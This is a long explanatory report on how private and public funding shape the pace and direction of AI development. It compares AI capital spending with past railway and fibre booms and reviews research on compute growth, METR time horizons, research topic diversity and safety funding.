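| Van Nieuwerburgh, March | 2.8% | Projected yearly average, 2025–2032 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | 3.6% | The same, with more spending on projects that open after 2032 |

AI spending has now passed that of the telecoms boom, but not the peak of railway spending in either country. It would exceed the American railways' average only if it kept growing or held its present level for years. Current figures may also be revised. In 2001, official estimates showed American business investment growing at an annual rate of 19.1% in one quarter of early 2000, but the estimate for that quarter is now 14.4% (Chinn 2026, *Nonresidential Fixed Investment in the DotCom Boom/Bust*).

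### How long the assets last

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion going to chips and other computing equipment and $2.6 billion to buildings and power supply. If the equipment lasts six years and everything else lasts 30, with each losing value evenly, then after six years the equipment is worth nothing and the rest is worth $2.1 billion, a quarter of the campus's original cost. Over the same period, a fibre network with a 25-year life would keep 76% of its value, and a railway with a 40-year life would keep 85%.

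The contrast is a little unfair to AI. Iron rails on busy Victorian lines wore out in 10 or 15 years, and the lasting assets were the land, tunnels and embankments. Old chips can also keep working on less demanding jobs. But data centres may age faster than railway tunnels, because each generation of chips tends to need more power and cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that some may be expensive to refit.

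AI chips have a short life, so companies need to earn income from them soon after buying them. A railway built ten years too early could still be used when passengers came, and fibre laid in 1999 was still useful in 2009. But a company that buys chips in 2026 and finds customers in 2033 will have to buy new chips to serve them. If AI spending collapsed, its most durable products might be power connections, trained researchers and models that anyone can download and copy.

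The projected American AI build-out would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year by 2032, about 9% of GDP, to give investors a 10% return, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation in Brown (2026), *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn around $100 billion a year. If they had to earn the full $3.7 trillion, their revenue would need to grow by more than 80% a year for six years, although cloud companies would also earn some of it from other customers.

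The position today looks healthier than before past busts, which typically began with networks that had few paying customers. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres already running. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year. Gildea also counted about 200 booms since the 18th century that needed heavy construction, and found that three in four ended in a bust, with a median fall in share prices of 58% within three years. These figures depend on what he counted as a boom, and the booms range from bicycles to nuclear power, but both the railways and fibre fit the pattern.

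### What is new about AI's funding

People who think AI will escape that pattern often point to its rich backers. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for enormous data centres mainly from profits, which was unusual for a boom of this size. Railway companies raised new money from shareholders to build their lines, and telecom companies borrowed to lay much of the 1990s fibre. Established companies did finance some earlier networks from earnings, as AT&T did with much of the American telephone system.

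That advantage is shrinking. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements expected that companies would have to move from operating cash to debt, and that private credit, or lending by investment funds instead of banks, would play a fast-growing role. Companies reached that point in 2026. Morgan Stanley, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, estimated that outside funding would cover more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for computing between 2025 and 2028.

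Large companies also support this borrowing when their own cash isn't involved. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana has $27 billion of debt on a project worth about $30 billion. A separate company owes the money, but Meta has promised to cover the shortfall if it leaves early and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum. Lenders accepted this much debt because they trusted Meta, whereas the fibre start-ups of the 1990s had no comparable backer. Profits therefore remain important to AI's build-out, but partly as security for loans.

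Companies now fund the most advanced AI research themselves, as they did with the transistor and the integrated circuit. Their ability to keep the results to themselves is more unusual. In 1952, for a fee of $25,000, AT&T taught other companies how to make transistors, and in 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. Texas Instruments and many smaller firms built on that knowledge. No such agreement covers the leading AI companies, which keep many of their methods secret.

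The best-supported claim is that AI companies raise extraordinary sums before listing. Amazon had raised less than $10 million before it went public in 1997, and Google about $26 million before its 2004 listing. Anthropic had raised $141 billion when it filed to list in 2026, more than 5,000 times as much as Google. Inflation explains only a factor of about two. Railway companies, by contrast, sold shares to the public before they had laid any track, so small investors shared the risk from the start. With AI, large funds and suppliers took most of the early risk and gains, and the public could buy only at a much higher price. Pension savers carried some of the risk without choosing it, through funds that invest in private companies.

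Governments buy a much smaller share of AI than they once did of chips. American federal AI contracts and similar agreements totalled about $4.6 billion between 2013 and 2024, roughly a third of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 alone. Secret purchases would raise the government's share, but probably not to anything near the 94% of integrated circuits it still bought in 1963. Governments weren't the main customers of the railways or the first internet companies either. They also help AI without buying it. Many American states, for example, exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which Van Nieuwerburgh notes can influence where companies build.

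### Carlota Perez on bubbles and deployment

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argued that bubbles are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. She identified five revolutions since 1771, each lasting roughly 50 to 60 years: early factories, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and computing.

Each technological revolution begins with an "installation" period. Investors disappointed by returns in older industries put money into the new technology, asset prices stop reflecting profits, and the resulting bubble funds infrastructure that cautious investors would not have financed. After a crash, governments reform finance and other institutions. Then, in the "deployment" period, established companies take over from speculators and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

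Some evidence suggests that AI is in what Perez calls the installation phase. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that data-centre investment had climbed sharply, while most American firms used AI lightly or not at all and AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far. But Perez has described AI as a development within the computing revolution, whose main bubble burst in 2000. On that view, AI should be part of the deployment phase, when speculation is supposed to matter less.

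The best objection to Perez's theory is that almost any new boom can fit somewhere in it, because it rests on only five cases, which she dated with hindsight. Deployment after 2000 should also have brought a long period of strong growth. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 and has grown by only 1.6% a year since. Perez blames governments for failing to make the necessary reforms after the crash. She may be right, but if deployment can be delayed indefinitely, investors can't use her theory to predict what will happen to AI in the next five years. The theory is more useful as a reminder that investors can lose their money on a technology that later proves its worth.

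### William Janeway on the state and speculators

William Janeway, a longtime venture investor at Warburg Pincus who trained as an economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can calculate the return on truly new research in advance. Someone therefore has to pay for it without demanding a reliable profit. Governments do this when they have another aim, such as defence or curing disease. Speculators do it during bubbles, when they expect to sell their shares at a higher price. In his account, the state pays for the science, speculators pay to build networks and try out uses, and ordinary businesses take over what works.

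The internet fits this pattern very well, and the failure of the clean technology boom also supports it. Government had paid for energy research but had not given start-ups the steady early orders that the military gave chip makers, and venture investors couldn't make up for the missing orders alone.

AI fits Janeway's account less well, because large companies do much of the job he gives to the state. He partly answers this by pointing out that AT&T, IBM and Xerox could fund open-ended research in the 20th century because they faced little competition, and Google's search business has played a similar role in AI.

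Janeway's critics can reasonably object that he judges bubbles by what survives, such as the fibre laid in the 1990s, and overlooks the houses, factories and medicines that the same money could have paid for. Slower investment might have built the useful lines and skipped many of the useless ones, though there is no way to test this. The case for a bubble is weakest when its main assets last only six years.

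He also thinks a bubble is more dangerous when it relies on bank lending, because its collapse can bring down the financial system and the economy, whereas a bubble in shares mostly hurts shareholders. The AI boom is becoming more dangerous by this measure. Morgan Stanley expected about 40% of the $2.9 trillion to be debt, and Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that borrowing could cover 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power supply. Private credit funds hold much of this debt, and their investors usually can't withdraw money overnight as bank depositors can, so the danger is probably smaller than if banks held it all.

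### Mariana Mazzucato on the entrepreneurial state

Mariana Mazzucato gives governments more credit than Janeway does. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argues that besides fixing gaps in the market, they took risks that investors avoided, chose directions for research and created new markets. She traces the iPhone's internet connection, satellite positioning, touchscreen and voice assistant to research that public agencies had supported, and argues that private companies then collected most of the profit.

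She wants the public to share more directly in such gains, and cites American clean-technology loans as an example. Taxpayers lost about half a billion dollars on Solyndra, but their gain on Tesla was limited to interest. The government had rights to buy about three million Tesla shares, but lost those rights when the company repaid its loan early. A venture fund would have insisted on keeping a stake in its one great success to pay for its failures.

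Critics such as the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply that public money in a technology's history doesn't prove that the technology needed it. Governments fund so much research that most modern products have some connection to it. A fair test would also have to count the failures and consider what companies would have done without the grants. Companies paid for most of the work that led to the integrated circuit, for example, but government orders almost certainly brought cheap chips sooner.

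Mazzucato's argument is strong for AI in the decades before 2012, when few companies would pay for university research, but much weaker for the models and data centres of the 2020s. Her point about sharing the gains doesn't depend on who deserves credit for an invention. Governments could ask for shares or royalties whenever they subsidise a data centre or lend to a chip maker, as the United States did with Intel. But a government that owns part of a company may protect it from competitors, or keep paying to save it when it fails.

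## What the funding mix does to the pace of development

Private money has made AI develop faster, mainly by paying for compute. Nobody can say exactly how much faster, because better training methods and help from AI itself have also contributed. Public research money works more slowly, but there is better evidence of what it achieves.

### From money to better models

AI labs spend most of their money on compute, staff and data. The data now includes problems and answers that labs pay specialists to write. A lab with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments, and hiring more researchers gives it more ideas to test.

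In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its training methods. A method that gets the same result from half the compute therefore improves capability as much as doubling the compute would. Funders can buy compute directly, but to improve methods they have to fund researchers and their experiments.

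### How fast spending has to grow

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, and a dollar buys h times as much computing as it did the year before. Spending on those runs must then grow by g/h. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5 for g, measured since 2020, and 1.49 for h, measured since 2023:

5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4

This is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5 times a year for the growth in training costs. A developer that spent $490 million on a model in 2025, as xAI did on Grok 4, would need about $1.6 billion in 2026 and $5.5 billion in 2027 to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four to six times a year, so the growth in spending could be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.0 times a year.

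Labs have limited their hardware spending by using the same chips for longer. The length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, so for training compute to grow 5 times a year, the computing power of the chips had to grow only 3.6 times (5 ÷ 1.4), and spending on them 2.4 times. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which making them longer stops being worthwhile. Labs would then have to increase their hardware spending 3.4 times a year to stay on the trend.

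The industry is growing more slowly than its largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which implies that spending on chips grows by a factor of about 1.7 (2.5 ÷ 1.49). This fits the 75% to 80% increase in capex that the four largest spenders planned for 2026. Frontier labs can outpace the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, their growth will depend on total chip production, and capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

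If spending on the largest training runs stopped growing, their compute would grow only as fast as chips improved.

| | Spending grows 3.4 times a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 5 times | 1.49 times |
| Time to double | 5.2 months | 1.7 years |
| Growth over three years | 125 times | 3.3 times |
| Time to grow a hundredfold | 2.9 years | 11.5 years |

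A lab with a flat budget could do better than this for a while by moving chips from customers to research.

### Better algorithms need compute too

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which means algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Training compute grew fivefold a year, so the combined gain was about 14-fold a year. Measured in doublings, compute supplied about 61% of that gain and algorithms 39%. The estimate is rough. The range for the halving time is five to 14 months, which puts the algorithms' share between 27% and 51%.

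If algorithms kept improving at that rate while spending stayed flat, the combined gain would be 4.2 times a year (2.8 × 1.49), or a little over half as many doublings as before. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a lab that doubled its researchers but not its compute would make progress 46% faster, while a lab that doubled both would make progress twice as fast. The exponents are assumptions. A lab whose researchers were already waiting for chips would gain less from hiring than the model predicts.

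*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a more pessimistic model. It concludes that the length of task AI can complete must grow in proportion to the growth in compute, because spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. With flat spending, progress would then be only a quarter as fast as now. The model rules out the possibility that AI could keep speeding up its own development without more compute. If it can, a funding freeze would matter less.

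### The recent pace

METR tracks progress with the time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then tests AI agents on the same tasks and works out how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and an AI agent usually works much faster.

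Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI models' time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. In March 2025, METR estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The longest horizon was then about an hour, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

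The trend holds up fairly well on these tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The results may also be a poor guide to ordinary work, which is messier and harder to score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

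Funding alone can't explain why progress sped up, because training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without this ability. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Labs train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and builds on decades-old university research.

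AI has also begun to speed up its own development. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that the team found most informative, because Anthropic insisted on keeping it confidential.

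Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for under 50% of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute explains part of the acceleration. The two causes are hard to separate, since a lab may buy the extra compute only because AI has given it more ideas to test. Even on METR's estimate, money matters, because Anthropic has to pay for the chips that run its AI assistants.

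### Venture capital in hot markets

Studies of other industries give better evidence of how particular kinds of funding affect innovation. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They compared quarters in which investors funded unusually many start-ups with quarters in which they funded fewer.

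| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value when going public | $376m | $200m |
| Patents in the first three years, if the firm later went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups first funded in busier quarters, when investors backed more companies, failed more often, but those that went public were worth more and had produced more important patents. A busier quarter led to about 21 public companies, compared with 12 for a quieter one, because investors had funded so many more start-ups. Companies in both groups took almost the same time to go public after their first funding, roughly four years. Busy markets therefore seem to bring more start-ups, and riskier ones, without making each company develop much faster.

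Promising technologies might have caused both the investment and the results. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at changes in venture investment that followed fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments often set their allocations to both kinds of fund at the same time, so money can reach venture investors for reasons unrelated to new technology. The effects were larger in this test. The test would still be misleading if the same optimism that drew money into buyout funds also encouraged riskier inventions two years later.

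In hot markets, experienced investors backed riskier companies and had larger successes, while less experienced investors had more failures without clearly larger successes.

The study's findings apply only partly to the current AI boom, because it measures activity by the number of start-ups funded. In the first nine months of 2026, the number of venture deals worldwide fell by 23% while total investment reached $698 billion. Much of the extra money has gone into very large funding rounds for a few labs, which may speed up those labs but doesn't produce the many separate attempts the study found in hot markets.

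### Public research and its long delays

Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues (2019) studied how NIH grants affect patenting by drug and biotechnology companies. The NIH's rules for ranking proposals sometimes give one research area more money than another of similar quality, so the researchers could compare areas whose funding differed mainly by luck. An extra $10 million in grants led to between two and three more company patents. About half of these concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for, so counting only the intended uses would have missed much of the benefit.

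Results from one programme may not apply to public research in general, a concern Clancy raises in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, avoid this problem by studying the whole country. They examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large federal agencies. To separate cause from effect, they used changes that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy at the time.

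More money for non-defence research led to more innovation and, later, higher business productivity. The December 2025 version of the study estimates the return at 140% to 210%, so adding a dollar to the stock of publicly funded research would raise business output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year. A shorter article, *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2024), attributes about a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War to government-funded research.

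These gains arrive slowly because agencies spend new money gradually (ITIF, 2023) and the effect on productivity takes most of a decade to show. Much of the research that Congress funds in 2026 will therefore have little effect on models released in 2027 or 2028.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no significant effect from defence research, possibly because the public has to wait longer to use the results, according to ITIF (2024). This average for all defence spending is a poor guide to AI, even though DARPA and the defence department are among the field's main public funders. Most defence R&D money goes on developing weapons and equipment, while DARPA has long paid university computer scientists who publish their work. The non-defence figure isn't a precise guide either, because it covers fields from medicine to space.

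### Do cheap models show that money matters less?

DeepSeek's V3 model raised this question at the end of 2024, with a final training run costing $5.6 million against GPT-4's reported $100 million or more two years earlier. But the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, that cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. Two years after a $100 million model, matching it should cost:

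$100 million ÷ (4.2 × 4.2) = $5.7 million

The close match with DeepSeek's figure is partly luck. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did more than follow the trend, but the $100 million probably covered more than a final training run.

DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the cost of buying chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the lab's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek later said it had turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1, for only $294,000, but that sum doesn't include the cost of V3 itself. In 2026 the lab raised $7.4 billion, which suggests that cheap training runs weren't enough to keep up.

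Extra money matters most to labs trying to reach a new level of capability first. Those labs also use efficiency gains to train better models instead of reducing their budgets. A lab willing to wait a year, by contrast, can match today's best models for about a quarter of the cost, and it can also learn from published work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity tasks.

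### How much do rival labs duplicate?

Some private research money pays for work that a competitor has already done. Anthropic said it removed information from METR's report because the material could speed up other developers. If so, some of those developers are probably spending money to rediscover what Anthropic already knows.

Suppose four labs each spend $10 billion on research, and half of each lab's work is common to all four. Their combined $40 billion pays for only $25 billion of distinct research, $5 billion unique to each lab plus the $5 billion they share. More funding still speeds up progress in this example, but by much less than it would if none of the work overlapped. The actual overlap is unknown because labs don't publish most of their failed experiments.

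Splitting the chips among rivals also limits the size of each training run. Four equal labs that pooled their chips could use four times as much compute in a single run. Training compute is currently growing fivefold a year, so pooling would give them a one-time lead of about ten months.

Duplication has some benefits. Four teams working on the same problem may try different methods, and one team can show that another's result was wrong. Rivalry also gives companies a reason to spend so much. A lab with no competitors might waste less of its budget but progress more slowly because it would feel less pressure.

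### If private funding fell suddenly

Young start-ups would probably suffer first, because they need to raise money every year or two. Novel companies would be hit hardest. In an earlier theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who expect money to become scarce fund less innovative companies. Investors can protect a start-up by giving it more money upfront, but then they lose much of the benefit of being able to stop funding it if an early test fails.

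Frontier labs that spend more than they earn would have to make cuts within months. They would probably cut experiments before services that bring in cash. In Tadepalli's model, a lab that lost half its research compute but kept all its researchers would make software progress 27% more slowly. Labs would also postpone their most expensive training runs. OpenAI would be in more danger than Anthropic, which has money from its November listing, though it also has large computing commitments.

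Data centres would take longer to respond. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so new ones would keep opening after the money stopped. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost and goes in near the end, so a company could finish a building and leave part of it empty. Contracts that can't be cancelled would limit such cuts, even at companies whose capital spending already exceeds their cash from operations.

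The world's total AI compute would keep growing even after a severe fall in spending, because existing chips would still work. The table is for a scenario in which sales of computing power grew by 2.5 times a year before the fall and no chips are retired.

| Spending on new AI chips | Growth in total compute, first year | Growth in total compute, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by about 1.7 times a year | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
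| Stays flat | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

Growth would be even slower as older chips wore out or became too expensive to run. But some researchers might get more compute than before. If failing labs gave up their chips, rental prices would fall, and universities and small companies could run experiments they can't afford today.

Research at large, profitable companies would mostly continue because their existing businesses pay for it, though these companies might cut it too. People would also keep finding uses for existing models, and downloadable ones would remain available even if their developers went bankrupt.

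Public grants would continue at first, but they are far too small to replace the lost money. Governments might soon cut them too, as DARPA did with its AI spending within a few years of the commercial slump in the 1980s. If they did, most of the damage would come in the 2030s or later, when companies would have fewer new discoveries and trained researchers to draw on.

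## What the funding mix does to the direction of research

Companies publish AI research on a narrower range of topics than universities do, as economists would expect of organisations that depend on sales. But most of the evidence comes from comparing papers after publication, which can't show that the source of the money caused the difference. Public funders and academic fashion have also narrowed the field.

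### Benefits that a funder can't capture

In papers published in 1959 and 1962, the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained why companies tend to spend too little on research. A company compares a project's cost with what it expects to earn, but much of the benefit goes to others, including firms that can "free-ride" on its discoveries (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *Reasons for public support of research and development*, 1998). Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen estimate in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* that an extra dollar of American corporate R&D now brings society about four times as much as it brings the company, up from three times in the 1980s.

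The same gap affects which projects companies choose. Suppose two projects cost $10 million each. Better advertising software would earn the company $12 million and be worth $3 million to everyone else. A method for checking medical AI would earn it $8 million and be worth $32 million to everyone else. The company will fund the advertising software, although the medical project is worth far more in total.

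Nelson later acknowledged, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, that companies can sometimes patent the results of basic research, which he had not expected. Companies can also spend too much in a crowded field, because some of the winner's earnings come from customers it takes from rivals. Some economic models therefore predict that competing firms will crowd into research with quick returns and neglect slower work that would be worth more.

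For AI, the theory predicts that privately funded researchers will work on problems closely tied to products. It also predicts that they will publish when doing so attracts customers or recruits, and keep results secret when rivals could use them. They would be expected to pay more attention to safety problems that would cost their own company money than to those that would mainly hurt other people.

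### Do companies study fewer topics?

The main study of research topics is *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020). They searched 1.84 million papers on the preprint server arXiv for AI research and used an algorithm to sort the words in the abstracts into about 560 topics. They then measured the diversity of topics in nine ways. Most of the measures rise when papers are spread evenly over many topics, and some also rise when those topics have little in common.

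The diversity of AI research increased after 2012, as researchers tried deep learning (neural networks with many layers) on new problems, but on most measures it stopped growing in about 2017. Papers with a company author were less diverse than other papers on all nine measures, based on repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, online advertising and software for graphics chips. Academics did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

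The result is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how many papers each produced. Companies studied a narrower range of topics in 15 of 18 estimates, but only five estimates were statistically significant. The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, and this may have influenced their choice of topics, but companies may also seek out universities that already share their interests.

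Later studies used other data and reached similar conclusions. Houssard examined about 9,250 papers with published code in four areas of AI and found that academic papers covered more topics in all four. Papers with at least one company author also combined topics in more conventional ways. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined 25 years of papers. It found that academic teams were several times more likely to produce unconventional work, while company teams were several times more likely to produce a model that set a performance record. Both differences remained after adjusting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

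Diversity in research isn't always a good thing, since some academics may work on older methods because they lack the skills or computers to use newer ones, as Klinger and colleagues acknowledge. The studies cover only published work, and their data end in 2020, before the largest labs became much more secretive, so nobody knows how varied those labs' research is today.

### Industry's influence on other researchers

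Companies wrote or co-wrote only a minority of the papers in these studies, but they could still steer the field if other researchers followed them. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, after adjusting for year and topic.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked at funding instead of employment. They used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who paid for the work. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because authors don't always name their funders and a company's own staff may have no outside funder to name.

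| Funding named in the paper, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Only public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median company-funded paper received nearly twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding. The study's headline comparison, that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact compared with 4% of those with other funding, is less reliable. Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. Because the h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, this calculation favours the smaller group.

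Funding type also explains little of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the correlation squared, about 1.8%. Companies may choose to fund already prominent researchers, and some of the most-cited papers describe free tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, that researchers cite whenever they use them.

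The study's results are good evidence that company-funded papers attract attention, but only weak evidence for its claim that company-funded research is increasingly insular. Company-funded papers cite one another more than the rest of the field cites them, but only by about two percentage points, and papers in the other two groups favour their own group even more. Company-funded papers also cite slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 years for papers with no named funder.

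### Who uses and releases open models

*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examines how scientists in all fields use AI. It covers 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited at least one of 590 AI models. The researchers used language models to identify each paper's funders and classify whether the paper used a model unchanged, built on it or just mentioned it. They also recorded whether anyone could download the model.

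The table shows differences in percentage points, adjusted for year, field, paper length and the other kinds of support. The comparison group for the first three rows is papers that named no funder. Of those papers, about 82% involved a downloadable model and 13% built on one.

| Support named in the paper | Downloadable model | Built on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding only | +5.0 | +4.7 |
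| Public and private funding | +3.0 | +5.8 |
| Private funding only | No clear difference | +6.3 |
| Cloud or model credits from companies | −3.8 | No clear difference |
| Donated hardware or supercomputer time | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Unlike donated chips, credits tie scientists to the company that issued them, so they could push scientists towards closed models. It is also plausible that causation runs the other way, because a scientist who has already decided to use OpenAI's models has a good reason to apply for OpenAI credits. Nobody assigned the funding at random, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

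The result for credits is also fragile. Only 940 papers acknowledged them, and the difference falls to 1.9 points after adjusting for model size, since the largest models are often closed. Among papers whose authors' countries are known, it falls to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The link with public funding is more robust, falling from 5.0 points to 2.0 and 3.3 in the same two checks but remaining statistically significant. Even so, the source of funding explains less than 1% of the variation between papers. "Private" funding in this study also includes charitable foundations, which may behave differently from companies.

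These figures concern the people who use models. Companies that develop models are selective about what they release. They withheld the training code for most of 2025's notable models, but Klinger and colleagues found that companies were more likely than academics to write papers that mention shared code. Both findings fit the theory, because free programming tools bring developers to a company's products, while releasing the training code for its best model would mainly help its rivals. Company researchers also seem to care less about formal publication. In Houssard's sample, 4.7% of papers by company teams had gone beyond a preprint to full publication, compared with 23.2% of papers by academic teams and 14.3% of papers by mixed teams.

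The theory doesn't explain DeepSeek and Meta as well, since both spent heavily on models that rivals could download. They may have hoped to attract staff and outside developers, or to weaken competitors that sell access to similar models. Private funding therefore doesn't always lead to secrecy, though a company with a different business might choose to keep its models closed.

### Who pays for safety research

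A company has an obvious reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or leaking their data, but less reason to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt others. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could lose at most $1 trillion, because its shareholders aren't liable for the rest.

Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety research. The table lists some of the main sources outside companies' own laboratories.

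| Funder or programme | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66m a year | Testing frontier models, and research on misuse and loss of control |
| Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59m over several years | Mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40m in 2025 | Technical research, including on models that deceive people or resist control |
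| NSF, with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $20m, from 2023 | University research on systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions |
| The Alignment Project | £15m, from 2025 | Grants financed by governments, companies and charities |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10m, from 2023 | Independent research, paid for by four AI companies and several donors |

The AI Security Institute, ARIA and Coefficient Giving together provide roughly $150 million a year, if ARIA spreads its money over four years. That is 0.1% to 0.25% of what American companies probably spent on all AI research in 2025.

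Companies may well spend more on safety than all these funders combined, but they don't publish the figures. If 1% of the $12.4 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on R&D computing in 2025 went on safety, that would be $124 million, not counting researchers' pay. The total also depends on what counts as safety. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give dangerous advice but also makes it a better product.

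The topics companies choose fit the theory fairly well. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Most were about learning from human feedback or explaining models' internal workings. The team found little on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, a problem that no single company could solve or profit from solving. Klinger and colleagues found that companies were also over-represented in research on adversarial attacks, which threaten companies' own products by altering an input to fool a model.

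Companies have more reason to avoid research that might discourage people from using their products. Google opposed publication of a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Two leaders of its ethics team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs in the dispute, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Research on social media shows a similar pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the papers it examined had ties to industry. Those ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and rarer in research on how the platforms work.

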